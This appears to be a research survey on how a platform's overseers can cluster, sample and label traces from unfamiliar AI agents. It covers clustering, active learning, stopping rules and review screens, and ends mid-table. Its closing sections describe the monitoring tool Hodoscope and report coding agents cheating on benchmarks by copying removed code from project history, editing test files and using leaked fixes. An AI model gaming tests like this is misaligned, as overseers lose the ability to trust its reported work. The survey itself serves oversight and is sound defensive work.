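A coherent cluster may be useless for labelling agents if it groups traces by task rather than by agent. If five different products all book flights on a platform, their traces share pages, vocabulary and order of events, so the algorithm may well put them together. An expert who reads three traces from that cluster, sees the same new agent each time and gives the rest the same label will mislabel the traces from the other four products. Lugoloobi and colleagues got weak results when they moved classifiers between Wikipedia and Amazon, which suggests that the task strongly affects a trace.

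Malware analysts have met a similar mismatch. In *Beyond Labeling*, Nadeem, Hammerschmidt and colleagues (2019) clustered the network connections of about 1,200 malicious programs from 15 families and found that programs from different families sometimes behaved identically. They suggest that either the family labels were wrong or the families really did share behaviour, and clustering alone can't settle which. The labels were inconsistent, since programs given the same family name by one labelling method had, on average, 4.2 different names under another.

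The representation of the traffic also had a large effect on the error rate. Clusters based on the sequence of the first 20 packets had an error rate of 8.3%, against 57.5% for an existing method that used averages and other summary statistics. Averages discard the order of events, which may be what distinguishes one type of agent from another in their traces.

*Divergent Paths* clusters only steps from repeated attempts at the same task, so differences between tasks can't affect the groups. A platform could similarly cluster its flight bookings separately from its shopping sessions, but types with few traces would then have even fewer for each task, and someone would have to match the clusters across tasks.

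Another approach is to combine many sessions of the same agent. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) groups 126 pairings of a coding harness and a model by 16 features, including which actions the agent takes, when it takes them and how errors spread. It uses the median over hundreds of runs for each pairing, which is more stable than any single run. The groups reflect behaviour rather than harness. In one harness, for example, weak models stopped early while strong ones explored for more than 40 turns. But the method works only if the overseer already knows which sessions came from the same agent, for instance because they share an account.

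### Letting known types guide the grouping

An overseer usually has plenty of labelled traces of known types, which ordinary clustering ignores. Generalised category discovery uses them to teach the system which differences matter. The survey *Category Discovery* (2025) distinguishes this method from novel category discovery, in which all the unlabelled items belong to new categories. In the generalised form, the unlabelled items are a mixture of known and new. The platform's flagged traces fit this form, since four out of five come from known types.

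Early methods learned an embedding from labelled and unlabelled items together, then clustered the items with a form of k-means. More recent methods train a classifier with one output for each known category and some spare outputs for new categories. Labels train the known outputs directly, but the spare outputs have to learn from indirect signals, such as whether two altered copies of an image get the same answer. The classifier therefore tends to assign items from new categories to known ones.

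Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery*, found that the usual way of scoring these systems hides this mistake. Spare outputs have no names, so the scorer picks the one-to-one matching of outputs to true categories that makes the most answers correct. It does this for the known outputs too, although they already have names. In an example with one known and one new category, 12 answers are correct if each output keeps its proper meaning, but 90 count as correct if the two meanings are swapped, so the usual method swaps them. The corrected method keeps the names of known outputs fixed and matches only the spare ones.

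The table shows accuracy on new categories for seven existing systems under both methods.

| Images | New categories | Usual scoring | Corrected scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 5 | 98–99% | 98–99% |
| Varied objects (ImageNet-100) | 50 | 78–92% | 78–92% |
| Bird species | 100 | 58–75% | 56–75% |
| Car models | 98 | 44–75% | 41–71% |
| Aircraft models | 50 | 50–58% | 48–57% |
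| Plant species (Herbarium 19) | 342 | 36–41% | 13–19% |

The systems do very well when categories look quite different, but badly when there are many similar ones. The largest overstatement of accuracy was 25.63 percentage points, for a system that fell from 38% to 13% on new plant species. Agents that share a model or a harness are probably similar to one another, more like two car models than like a cat and a lorry.

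Two other conditions favoured the systems. As is common practice in these tests, the systems received the number of categories, which the platform doesn't know, although methods for estimating it exist. The bird collection had about 22 unlabelled images per category, far more than the platform's smallest type could supply. *Video Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) has since extended the approach to video, but the figures above come from photographs and can't predict accuracy on agent traces.

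An overseer can apply the basic idea without training anything, by adding some labelled traces of known types to the flagged ones before clustering. A cluster that contains many labelled traces of one product is probably made up of false alarms, and a cluster with none should go to an expert. If the clusters separate the labelled traces by task instead of by product, the overseer should change the summary question before anyone starts reading.

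### Asking whether two traces are the same type

People can also group items by repeatedly judging whether two of them are of the same type. They don't need a name for the type or a list of possible types. AIhub's *Crowdsourced clustering via active querying* (2024) describes one such procedure. The first item forms a cluster and represents it. A person compares each later item with the representatives of the existing clusters, and an item that matches none of them starts a new cluster.

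With n items and k types, this takes at most nk questions if every answer is right. The 240 novel traces and five types therefore need at most 1,200 questions, while comparing every pair would take 28,680. Trying the largest cluster first reduces the number further. If the detector caught the same share of each type, the 240 traces would divide into groups of 120, 72, 32, 12 and 4. The 120 would need one question each, the 72 would need two, and so on, for a total of about 430. In the worst case, no method can do much better than the simple one. *Clustering Via Crowdsourcing* (2016) shows that an unfavourable arrangement can require (n − k)(k − 1) questions, or 940 here.

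These counts assume that each question can depend on the answers so far. If the questions must all be chosen in advance, the number needed grows with n² instead of nk, according to *Learning Partitions with Optimal Query and Round Complexities* (2025). If experts answer in a few large batches, the number falls somewhere between the two. *Randomized Algorithms for Learning Partitions with Near Optimal Query Complexity* (2026) studies this trade-off when the number of types is unknown.

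Even with few questions, someone still has to read all 240 traces, which would take 48 hours and exceed the budget. These figures also leave out the 970 false alarms. Same-type questions are more useful for joining clusters that an algorithm has already made. For example, if k-means divided the novel traces into 20 small clusters, an expert could read one typical trace from each and merge the clusters into five types with at most 100 questions. Any errors in the small clusters would carry over into the merged types.

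Grouping takes more questions when some of the answers are wrong. In *Clustering with Noisy Queries*, Mazumdar and Saha (2017) assume that each answer is wrong with probability p and that repeating a question always brings the same answer. They prove that any method needs at least on the order of nk ÷ (1 − 2p)² questions, and that on the order of nk log n ÷ (1 − 2p)² is enough. Compared with perfect answers, the divisor multiplies the number of questions by about 1.6 when one answer in ten is wrong, by 2.8 at one in five and by 25 at two in five. The formulas leave out constant factors, so they don't give actual totals.

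*Optimal Clustering with Noisy Queries via Multi-Armed Bandit* (Xia and Huang, 2022) nearly closed the gap between the two bounds. The main term in the number of comparisons its method needs is of order n(k + log n) ÷ (1 − 2p)², but another term contains k⁸, which is 390,625 for five types. The guarantee covers only clusters whose size is at least of order k⁴ log n ÷ (1 − 2p)², so it applies to enormous collections and not to a type with four or five traces. Mazumdar and Saha explain why very small types are a problem for any method. Suppose trace B belongs with either A or C, and no other traces belong with any of the three. Only comparing B with A and with C can show where B belongs. If those answers may be wrong and repeating the comparisons doesn't help, some risk of error will always remain.

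The crowdsourcing experiment relied on repetition, putting each question to different people until their answers clearly favoured one option. The researchers assumed that people's errors were independent and that they did better than guessing. AIhub reports that this method worked much better than asking about random pairs when sorting bird photographs into 20 small groups, and that both approaches did well with three large groups of dog breeds. In *Crowdsourced Clustering via Active Querying*, the paper AIhub describes, Chen, Vinayak and Hassibi (2023) conclude that choosing questions adaptively helps most when groups are small, and that random pairs can be more efficient when groups are large. New types of agent often start with few traces, so the adaptive method seems the better fit.

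People's errors may not be independent, however, if two agents look alike to everyone, and Mazumdar and Saha found that majority votes sometimes increased the errors in real crowdsourced data. In the dog experiment, differently groomed poodles also formed a separate cluster because people had judged by appearance. Reviewers of agents could just as easily separate two sessions of the same product because only one ran with automatic approval, so they need to know which differences count.

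### How pure is a cluster?

Purity is the share of a cluster's members that belong to its most common true type. A cluster of 100 traces, 80 of them from one agent, has a purity of 80%. Purity doesn't measure whether traces of the same type end up in the same cluster. An algorithm can therefore raise it just by making more and smaller clusters, since a cluster with a single member is always 100% pure.

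The overseer doesn't know the true types and has to estimate a cluster's purity by reading a few members. If only three are read, their agreement is weak evidence that the whole cluster should share a label. In a large cluster with 80% purity, three random members all come from the main type 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so about half the time the overseer would find nothing wrong, even though one label in five will be false. *Semantic Feature Analysis* has a model name each cluster from a sample of this size.

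If a share q of a large cluster doesn't belong to its main type, the chance that m randomly chosen members all do is (1 − q)^m. If all m members do belong, setting this chance to 5% and solving for q gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the share that doesn't.

| Members read, all agreeing | Impurity could still be as high as | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 36 minutes |
| 10 | 26% | 2 hours |
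| 30 | 10% | 6 hours |
| 59 | 5% | 12 hours |

The traces the expert reads from each cluster must be a random sample. Those nearest the cluster's centre are the most typical, so reading only those would make the cluster look purer than it is. The calculation also assumes that the expert identifies each trace correctly.

If the novel traces formed five clean clusters, the experts could read 30 traces from each of the three largest and all 16 traces in the other two combined, which would take about 21 of their 40 hours. A real algorithm would probably produce more clusters, including many of false alarms. With 20 clusters of at least 30 traces each, reading 30 from each would take 120 hours, three times what the experts have.

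## Which cases should experts read first?

The platform's experts can check only some clusters thoroughly and must leave most traces unread. Which traces they should read depends on what the labels are for.

To find every type, the experts need to read at least one trace of each, so once they have seen a type they should look for others. To train a classifier, they need to label examples that improve its decisions, which may include many traces of one type. To estimate how common each type is, they need a random sample, or at least one in which every trace had a known chance of selection. If they read only the strangest traces, strange types will seem more common than they are.

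Most active learning research is about training classifiers, and nearly all the results below come from photographs, short texts or astronomical records, so they are only a rough guide to agent traces.

### How each strategy scores a trace

Active learning usually runs in rounds. An algorithm scores the unread items, people label those with the best scores, and the algorithm uses the new labels to score the rest again. The table lists common scoring rules. Most of the definitions come from *Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022). In the table, *p* is the probability that a classifier gives to a type, with *p*₁ for the most likely type and *p*₂ for the second most likely.

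| Strategy | Score | Read first |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Any trace, with equal chances |
| Uncertainty: least confidence | *p*₁ | Lowest score |
| Uncertainty: margin | *p*₁ − *p*₂ | Lowest score |
| Uncertainty: entropy | −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over all types | Highest score |
| Diversity (CoreSet) | Distance to the nearest trace already chosen | Highest score |
| Typicality | 1 ÷ average distance to the 20 nearest traces | Highest score |

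The three uncertainty rules can select different traces. Suppose a classifier gives trace A probabilities of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02 for three known types, and trace B 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Margin sampling selects A because its two most likely types have almost equal probabilities. Least confidence selects B because its highest probability is lower than A's, and entropy selects B because its probabilities are more spread out.

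All three can miss new types because, as in novelty detection, a new agent that resembles a known one may get a high probability for the wrong type. It would then go to the back of the queue. Diversity and typicality need only embeddings, so an overseer can use them before anyone has labelled any cases.

### Small budgets and large budgets

Hacohen and colleagues argued that people should label typical cases when they can label only a few, and cases where the classifier's predictions are uncertain when they can label many.

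Their argument starts from a simple model. The data fall into an easy region and a hard one, and the classifier learns each separately. In their worked example, the easy region holds 80% of the data, error falls exponentially as labels accumulate, and a label in the hard region does only a tenth as much good as one in the easy region. With *m* labels spread in proportion, the total error is

0.8*e*^(−0.8*m*) + 0.2*e*^(−0.02*m*).

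Extra labels in the easy region reduce this error at a rate of 0.8*e*^(−0.8*m*), and extra labels in the hard region at a rate of 0.02*e*^(−0.02*m*). When *m* is 1, the rates are 0.36 and 0.02, so the easy region is the better place for the next label. When *m* is 10, they are 0.0003 and 0.016, because the classifier has almost nothing left to learn about the easy region. The rates are equal when *m* is about 4.7. The units are arbitrary, so 4.7 doesn't correspond to any real number of labels, but the example shows why the best strategy can reverse.

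Hacohen and colleagues applied this idea in a method called TypiClust. It embeds all the items and divides them into as many clusters as there will be labels in total, including those already assigned. It then picks the most typical item from each of the largest clusters that contain no labelled item. Clustering is necessary because the most typical items in a collection tend to be near-copies of one another.

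In tests on standard photograph collections, with one to ten labels per class in each round, TypiClust beat every other strategy by a wide margin, while the uncertainty and diversity methods did no better than random choice. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of everyday objects and animals, a system that also learned from the unlabelled images reached 93.2% accuracy with ten labelled images chosen by TypiClust, 39.4 percentage points higher than with ten chosen at random.

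Uncertainty sampling might have failed only because a classifier trained on so few labels estimates its uncertainty poorly. To check, Hacohen and colleagues trained a separate network on every label in CIFAR-10 and used its much more reliable margins to choose the cases. Choosing the most uncertain cases still worked badly, which supports their view that these are the wrong cases to learn from at the start. They did not determine how many labels are needed before the strategy should change.

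*No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (Rauch, Wirth and colleagues, 2025) tested these strategies on ten text classification tasks, with embeddings from five leading language models and two much smaller ones. TypiClust was most often the best way to choose which cases to label first, up to about 250 or 300 labels. Beyond that, random choice was competitive. TypiClust's advantage was clearest on bank customers' enquiries with 77 classes, where it lasted past 500 labels with good embeddings, and it was marginal on a task with two classes. CoreSet did consistently worse than random choice.

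Rauch and colleagues also found that TypiClust's early advantage usually disappeared within five to ten rounds of labelling. After the opening rounds, margin sampling was most often the best strategy, but it was best mainly on easy tasks. On harder ones, including the banking enquiries, entropy and BADGE (a method that combines uncertainty with diversity) did better.

Results from 2026 also support choosing the cases a classifier is least sure about, once it has enough to learn from. *probly* (2026) reports that margin sampling remained the best strategy in tests on tabular data and photographs. Methods that try to isolate the uncertainty caused by a lack of data did no better than measures of total uncertainty. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) compares ways of estimating uncertainty in models that handle both text and images. The ranking of these methods changed when the researchers used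 them to choose training cases, and one method did badly, probably because the training sets were small. *Uncertainty Herding* (2024) proposes a single method for all labelling budgets, so an overseer would not have to guess when to switch methods.

*TRACE*, the test on agent traces, fits this pattern, since uncertainty sampling did modestly better than random choice at 300 labels. The platform's 200 readings are in the range where choosing typical cases worked best for text.

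However, these tests measure a classifier's accuracy on a fixed list of classes, and a rule that suits that purpose may overlook a rare type. TypiClust takes the largest unlabelled clusters first. It also judges how typical a trace is by how close its 20 nearest neighbours are. If a type has only four flagged traces, each has at most three neighbours of its own type. If the other 17 are far away, all four traces will look untypical, however alike they are.

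### Active Generalized Category Discovery

*Active Generalized Category Discovery* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) addresses a problem closer to the platform's. In generalised category discovery, labelled examples of known classes guide the grouping of the remaining examples. The paper adds a step in which the system can request labels for 100 to 500 images from an annotator.

Their selection rule combines novelty, diversity and informativeness. For novelty, it considers only images that the classifier currently assigns to a new class. For diversity, it takes the same number from each of those classes. It measures informativeness by the margin. In the early rounds, it chooses the images with the largest margins, about which the classifier is most confident, because the clusters for new classes are still unstable and difficult cases would disturb them further. Once the match between the annotator's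 labels and the system's clusters stops changing during a round, the rule switches to the smallest margins. Hacohen and colleagues also start with clear cases.

The table shows accuracy on new classes.

| Images | Questions asked | No questions | Random | Entropy | Ma and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 70% | 80% | 71% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 57% | 60% | 55% | 67% |
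| ImageNet-100 | 500 | 58% | 69% | 61% | 76% |
| Bird species | 500 | 41% | 61% | 56% | 67% |
| Car models | 500 | 14% | 35% | 31% | 39% |
| Aircraft models | 500 | 32% | 49% | 36% | 56% |

Asking about random images brought most of the improvement for birds, cars and aircraft. Choosing images by entropy did worse than choosing them at random in every collection, and on CIFAR-100 it gave worse results for new classes than asking nothing.

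Separate tests of the selection criteria show that novelty is useful by itself. On CIFAR-100, choosing at random among images assigned to new classes raised accuracy on those classes from 60% to 66%. Adding a preference for uncertain images reduced it to 64%, and spreading the questions evenly over the new classes brought it up to 67%. The bird results followed the same pattern.

An overseer who can ask experts very few questions should expect a smaller gain from the rule. With 90 questions for 200 bird species, the rule's overall accuracy was 53.4%, compared with 52.9% for random choice. Ma and colleagues used the usual scoring method, which Wang, Xu and colleagues later found can overstate accuracy on new categories.

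Ma and colleagues also counted how many new classes the annotator saw, which matters more to an overseer who wants to find every type. After 500 questions, the annotator had seen 93% of the 98 new car models with random selection, 85% with selection by entropy and 98% with Ma and colleagues' rule.

Its successors have mostly replaced the annotator with a language model. *GLEAN* (Zou, Singh and colleagues, 2025) builds on two such systems from 2024, Loop and ALUP. It uses a language model to identify which items resemble the most ambiguous ones, describe each new category, and then assign the ambiguous items to those descriptions. On the banking enquiries, GLEAN reached 77% accuracy when a quarter of the categories were already known, against 71% for the best method without a language model. Its accuracy fell to 31% when only 5% were known. GLEAN also received the true number of categories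 in advance.

### Searching for rare types

In *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection* (2004), Pelleg and Moore directly studied how to find every type. They described an astronomer with a huge sky survey in which 99.9% of objects are well understood. Of the remaining anomalies, 99% are dull, such as satellite trails and image-processing faults, and 1% deserve further study. They scored each method by how many types an expert had seen after a given number of labels.

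One study fitted a model that describes the data as overlapping groups and compared several ways of choosing records. Choosing the records that fit the whole model worst can miss a small class lying between two large groups, where nothing looks especially unlikely. The study's own method, called "interleave", takes the worst-fitting members of each group in turn, because a record that looks ordinary in the whole collection may look out of place within its own group.

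An expert using this method on a catalogue of 1.4 million objects would have found the smallest class, which had 24 members, after labelling 250 objects. Random choice would have taken about 58,000 labels on average. But random choice did best in the long run on noisy measurements of abalones, a kind of shellfish. Choosing the most ambiguous records did worse than random choice on artificial data, because such records usually lie between classes that the model already has.

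He and Carbonell (2007), in *Nearest-Neighbor-Based Active Learning for Rare Category Detection*, search for places where the density of records changes sharply. If a common class is spread out smoothly, a small, tight class will show up as a sudden rise in density. They report finding each rare class with a fraction of the labels that interleave needed. Their method should suit a new agent that behaves almost identically in every session, but an erratic agent's sessions would not form a tight group.

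These results favour reading a few unusual members of each cluster as well as typical ones. If the clustering has put the platform's smallest type in a large cluster of false alarms, that type's traces are more likely to be at the cluster's edge than at its centre.

Sometimes the overseer already has one example of a type, perhaps from another company's incident report. *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (2020) describes a way to use such an example. The method was developed to identify which meaning a word has in a sentence, using a dictionary's example of each meaning, including rare ones. The algorithm first looks for sentences whose embeddings are close to the example, then switches to uncertainty sampling once it has found some. It stops searching for a meaning once there is enough evidence that the meaning is too rare to matter. In experiments, adding this search considerably reduced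 the number of labels needed to reach a target accuracy.

This method can't find a type that nobody has an example of. But once the experts find one trace of a new type, they can read its nearest neighbours, including traces that the novelty detector did not flag. The platform's smallest type has five traces, and the detector flagged four of them. Reading the neighbours of one flagged trace could lead the experts to the other three, and perhaps to the one the detector missed.

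### Weighting by possible harm

A rare type may matter more than a common one if it can do more damage. An overseer could multiply the chance that a cluster contains a new type by the harm the type might do, and have experts read the clusters with the highest products first. Suppose one cluster has a 20% chance of containing a new type that could cost the platform £1,000, and another has a 2% chance of containing one that could cost £50,000. The expected losses are £200 and £1,000, so the experts would read the second cluster first.

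Nobody knows how harmful a type of agent is until someone has examined it. Methods that aim at particular rare classes have the same problem. *SIMILAR* (2021), which selects images by their resemblance to classes of interest, recommends a diversity rule until users have found the rare classes. It says users may learn of these classes from recurring mistakes during a trial, such as a detector that keeps missing bicycles at night, or from knowledge of the field. An overseer facing a new type of agent may have neither. Pelleg and Moore avoid the problem by letting the expert see the anomalies before deciding which are useful.

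Some signs of possible harm are visible before anyone knows an agent's type. A script can find traces in which an agent made a payment, changed a password or downloaded thousands of records. Weighting traces by these actions is therefore safer than weighting them by a guessed type. An agent that did nothing alarming this month may still be capable of it, so the weights should decide only some of what experts read. Nobody appears to have tested harm weighting on agent traces.

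### Dividing the 200 readings

If experts read a random share *f* of a pool, the chance that they miss all *n* traces of a type is about (1 − *f*)^*n*. The table applies this formula to the invented example, where experts read 200 traces, either from the whole month or from the 1,210 that the detector flagged. The detector flags 80% of the traces of each new type.

| Traces of the type | Flagged | Chance of meeting it, whole month | Chance of meeting it, flagged only |
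|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 120 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 90 | 72 | 84% | Almost 100% |
| 40 | 32 | 55% | Almost 100% |
| 15 | 12 | 26% | 89% |
| 5 | 4 | 10% | 51% |

Reading flagged traces at random is therefore a good way to find all but the smallest type. But about 160 of the experts' 200 readings would be false alarms, many of them nearly identical.

Suppose instead that an algorithm has divided the flagged traces into 40 clusters of about 30, and the experts read three random traces from each. This takes 120 readings, or 24 hours. If the smallest type's four traces have a cluster to themselves, the experts are certain to see it. If those traces are scattered among clusters of 30, or all fall in one of them, the chance is about 35%, roughly the same as with 120 random readings. Clustering therefore helps a great deal when it isolates a small type, and otherwise does about as well as random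 reading unless the type is hidden in a very large cluster. Three readings from a cluster of 100 traces would find it only 12% of the time.

Reading the same number of traces from clusters of different sizes distorts estimates of how common each type is. The overseer can correct for this by weighting each trace by the cluster's size divided by the number read from it. If experts read three traces per cluster, each counts as ten in a cluster of 30 and as 30 in a cluster of 90. This works only if the experts choose traces at random within each cluster, so the estimate should exclude any extra traces they pick for being typical, odd or possibly harmful.

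After the first pass, the experts have 80 readings left. The table shows what they could get by spending them all in one way.

| Use of the 80 readings | Result |
|---|---|
| Seven more in each of 11 clusters | If all ten readings agree, up to six of the cluster's 30 traces could still be of other types, instead of up to 18 after three readings |
| All the remaining traces in two clusters, with 26 readings left over | An expert label for every trace in both |
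| Random flagged traces | A 26% chance of meeting the smallest type, if they have not met it yet |
| Random traces among the 8,790 not flagged | A 42% chance of seeing at least one novel trace that the detector missed |

Six and 18 are 95% upper limits, under the same assumptions as the purity calculation. A second opinion on a doubtful trace would use one of the same 80 readings.

### When to stop looking for new types

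To choose among these uses, the overseer needs a rough estimate of how many traces belong to types that nobody has seen yet. Sampson's *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation* illustrates the problem with a birdwatcher who logs 1,000 birds of 30 species. If the birdwatcher treats each species' share of the log as the chance that the next bird will belong to it, those chances add up to one. That leaves no chance of seeing a species not yet logged, such as a nightingale that occasionally visits the garden.

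Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found a simple way to estimate the chance that the next trace will reveal a new type. Suppose the experts have read *n* random traces, and *N*₁ types have occurred exactly once. Each of those *N*₁ traces would have revealed a new type if it had come last. The traces came in random order, so each was equally likely to come last, and the chance that the last reading would reveal a new type was about *N*₁ ÷ *n*. The chance is almost the same for the next reading.

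The algebra confirms this. If type *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of a large pool, the chance of seeing it exactly once in *n* readings is *npᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^(*n* − 1). Adding this up over all types gives the expected value of *N*₁, and dividing by *n* leaves

Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^(*n* − 1).

Each term is the chance that *n* − 1 readings miss a type and the next one finds it, so the sum is exactly the chance that the *n*th reading finds an unseen type. The same reasoning holds if the experts count only types that were new to the platform, so they can ignore familiar products among the false alarms.

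The overseer can turn the estimate into a stopping rule by inverting it. Finding the next new type will take about *n* ÷ *N*₁ more readings, and the search should stop when those readings would take more expert time than a new type is worth. Suppose the 120 readings from equal clusters, which are close to a random sample, contain 12, 7, 3 and 1 traces of four new types and none of the fifth. Then *N*₁ is 1, the estimate is 1 ÷ 120, or 0.8%, and the next new type should take about 120 more readings, but the experts have only 80 left.

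An estimate based on one trace is very rough. In this example the true figure is four in the 1,090 unread flagged traces, or 0.4%. If the experts had read a second trace of the fourth type, *N*₁ and the estimate would both have been zero, although the fifth type was still unseen. *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* includes five simulations, each with 100 random draws from 1,000 equally common types. The estimated chance of an unseen type ranged from 84% to 96%, when the truth was about 90%. The total number of types calculated from these estimates ranged from 575 to 2,450.

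The estimate also applies only to the pool the readings came from. A low figure for flagged traces gives no information about a type that the detector misses, and this month's figure may not hold next month.

In the example, the rule favours checking the types already found over searching for another. If the 23 novel traces came from eight clusters, reading seven more random traces from each cluster would use 56 of the remaining 80 readings. The experts could use the last 24 to read the nearest neighbours of the trace whose type they have seen only once, starting with any in which the agent made a payment or changed an account.

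## How should a cluster be shown to a reviewer?

In the invented example, an expert spends about 36 minutes on each cluster in the first pass, enough to read three of its roughly 30 traces in full. The expert then has to decide whether one label fits all of them. That decision depends partly on what else the review screen shows and which answers it accepts.

Of the studies below, only *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) looked at a review screen for AI agents, and the researchers did the reviewing themselves. The other evidence comes from people sorting plankton images, web pages and photographs. It is useful for designing a screen, but not for predicting how quickly or accurately experts would label traces.

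### What to put on the screen

| Item | What it helps the expert decide | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Typical members, near the cluster's centre | What most of the cluster does | They make the cluster look purer than it is |
| Borderline members, far from the centre | Whether a second type is present | A few odd sessions can make a good cluster look mixed |
| Random members | How much of the cluster a label fits | A small sample can miss a small subgroup |
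| Similar traces of the nearest known type | Whether the type is really new | They may share only a task |
| Written summary | What to look for | It may omit the difference that matters |
| Raw trace | Whether the summary is right | The expert has time for very few |

The expert should see the nearest known type alongside the cluster, because a habit can look distinctive until they see it in another agent. For example, Browser Use clears each text field before filling it. An expert who sees an unfamiliar agent do the same should compare its traces with Browser Use's before deciding that the agent is new.

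Borderline members are easier to judge next to typical ones. The software in *MorphoCluster* (Schröder, Kiko and Koch, 2020) sorts plankton images and arranges each cluster so that neighbouring images are as different as possible. In a mixed cluster, this puts unlike images side by side. Sorting them by similarity might make the change from one kind to the other too gradual to notice. A review screen for agents could arrange short extracts of their behaviour the same way, such as records of how each agent filled in one form.

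Some experimental evidence favours summaries over raw data. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports a Microsoft study in which people looked at examples and thought of features that a classifier could use to tell categories apart. People came up with better features when they saw visual summaries than when they saw raw data, and they preferred the summaries. Showing whole sets of examples instead of pairs helped only when people also had visual summaries, which suggests that an expert would gain little from a page of 30 raw traces.

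Reviewers should still be able to reach the raw data easily. Amershi also describes ModelTracker, which combines an overview of a classifier's results with direct access to the individual examples. People analysed performance faster and more accurately with it than with an ordinary table of right and wrong predictions. Neither experiment asked people to label clusters.

*OW-CLIP* (Duan, Xue and colleagues, 2025) summarises a cluster as a list of short phrases. The system clusters the objects in photographs that its detector doesn't recognise, and a person names the clusters that seem to form a class. A language model then suggests phrases describing what such an object looks like, and the person keeps the suitable ones. A list is easier to correct than a paragraph, because the reviewer can delete one phrase and keep the rest. But the language model works from the name of the class. That is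 enough for a zebra, which its training data covers, but phrases about a new type of agent would have to come from the agent's traces.

### Splitting, merging and deferring

Suppose a cluster of 30 traces contains 24 from a familiar product and six from a new agent. If the expert has to give the whole cluster one label, at least six traces will be labelled wrongly. The expert therefore needs a way to split the cluster.

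MorphoCluster saves reviewers from splitting mixed clusters by hand. When a reviewer rejects a mixed cluster, the software returns its images to the pool and clusters them again in the next round. Schröder and colleagues argue that this makes people more willing to reject clusters, because a good cluster should reappear later and a wrong rejection wastes only time. A platform could copy this, but it should keep the expert's labels for any traces already read, since each trace took 12 minutes to read.

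Reviewers also need to merge clusters, because an algorithm may split one type across several clusters. Without merging, the platform would overcount new types, and different experts might give the same type different names. Before naming began, the plankton images were in 1,192 clusters. The software arranged these in a tree with similar clusters close together, and the reviewer reduced them to 280 named categories.

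An expert should answer "none of these" when there is enough evidence to judge and no existing label fits. A closed-set classifier can't reject every known label this way. The expert should defer when a trace is too short to judge or a possible type has appeared only once. If one button covers both cases, the overseer won't know which clusters need more reading and which need a new name.

Experts may also change their minds about what a label means while they work. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) calls this "concept evolution". Amershi reports that nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart, and that each expert's two labels for a page matched 81.7% of the time on average. For six of the nine, the change was statistically significant. Carelessness may explain some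 of the inconsistency, but a screen that makes labels hard to revise would preserve it whatever the cause.

Structured labelling lets people form smaller groups within each broad label. In Amershi's example, someone sorting web pages into "cat" and "not cat" comes across lions. They can put the lion pages in a separate group, tag it, and later move the whole group to the other label. People who used this method revised their labels more often and labelled more consistently than those using the traditional method. That doesn't prove their labels were more accurate, since a person can make the same mistake every time.

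The method would suit questions an overseer hasn't settled yet. If an expert isn't sure whether Claude Code running with automatic approval is a separate type, those sessions can stay in a tagged group until someone decides, and that one decision will label them all.

Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) apply a similar idea to groups of online workers in *Revolt*. They point out that it is often impractical to write complete instructions, even for concepts that seem simple, and that workers fill the gaps differently. Screening out poor workers doesn't solve this, because honest workers can disagree. Revolt uses their disagreements to find ambiguous items and groups related ones, so that whoever needs the labels can decide afterwards how to label them.

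### How Hodoscope compares groups

Hodoscope helps people find misbehaviour that nobody has described in advance. It relies on the observation that such behaviour is often much more common in one group of agents than in others. The groups might be different models on the same test, or one model on different sets of tasks.

It works on single actions, meaning tool calls. A language model summarises each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for why. The summary must leave out the names of files, libraries and projects, so that two agents doing the same thing in different projects get almost the same summary. This is meant to stop actions from clustering by task. The summary must also mention any failure.

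Hodoscope embeds the summaries and uses t-SNE to place the actions on a flat map, with similar ones close together. To prevent the largest group from dominating the map, it adds copies of points from smaller groups before running t-SNE and discards the copies afterwards.

Next, Hodoscope estimates how densely each group's actions are packed at every point on the map. It places a small bell-shaped hill over each action and adds up the hills. If there are *K* groups and *f*_g(*p*) is the density of group *g* at point *p*, the density difference is

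Δ_g(*p*) = *f*_g(*p*) − [1 ÷ (*K* − 1)] × Σ *f*_h(*p*),

where the sum covers every group *h* other than *g*. This is the group's own density minus the average density of the others. For example, if three groups have densities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2 at some point, the difference for the first group is 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45.

The map shows positive differences in red and negative ones in blue. A reviewer can click on any point to see the summary, the original action, its place in the session and its density difference. The reviewer can also search for keywords and hide groups.

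For reviewers who prefer a list, Hodoscope ranks the actions in the group of interest. It starts with the action that has the highest weight, then repeatedly adds the one with the highest score:

score(*i*) = *w*(Δ_g(*x*ᵢ)) × min ‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖.

Here *x*ᵢ is the action's position on the map, and the minimum is its distance to the nearest action *j* already on the list. The weight *w* runs from 0.1 to 1 for positive density differences and from 0 to 0.1 for negative ones. An action with a weight of 0.9 at a distance of 0.2 scores 0.18, while one with a weight of 0.5 at a distance of 1 scores 0.5 and is added to the list first. The rule is like CoreSet with an added preference for actions that are typical of one group. It keeps the reviewer from reading near-copies one after another.

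### How soon the first problem appears

Zhong and colleagues tested Hodoscope on about 63,700 actions by coding agents. The tests came from three benchmarks:

- In Commit0, agents have to rewrite code that the benchmark's makers removed. The old code was still in the project's history, where an agent could copy it. The comparison was between the model MiniMax-M2.5 and 14 others.
- In ImpossibleBench, an agent can pass only by cheating. The comparison was between GPT-5's actions on these tasks and on the ordinary versions.
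- In SWE-bench, agents fix known software faults. An early evaluation of the model iQuest-Coder-V1 had left the correct fixes visible in the projects' history. The comparison was with four other models.

To measure how much reading the tool would save, they wrote fixed rules that marked clear cases of misbehaviour, such as editing a test file or using certain commands to look through a project's history. They then recorded the first marked action's position in the list. The table gives averages over ten runs, each on a random half of the data.

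| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
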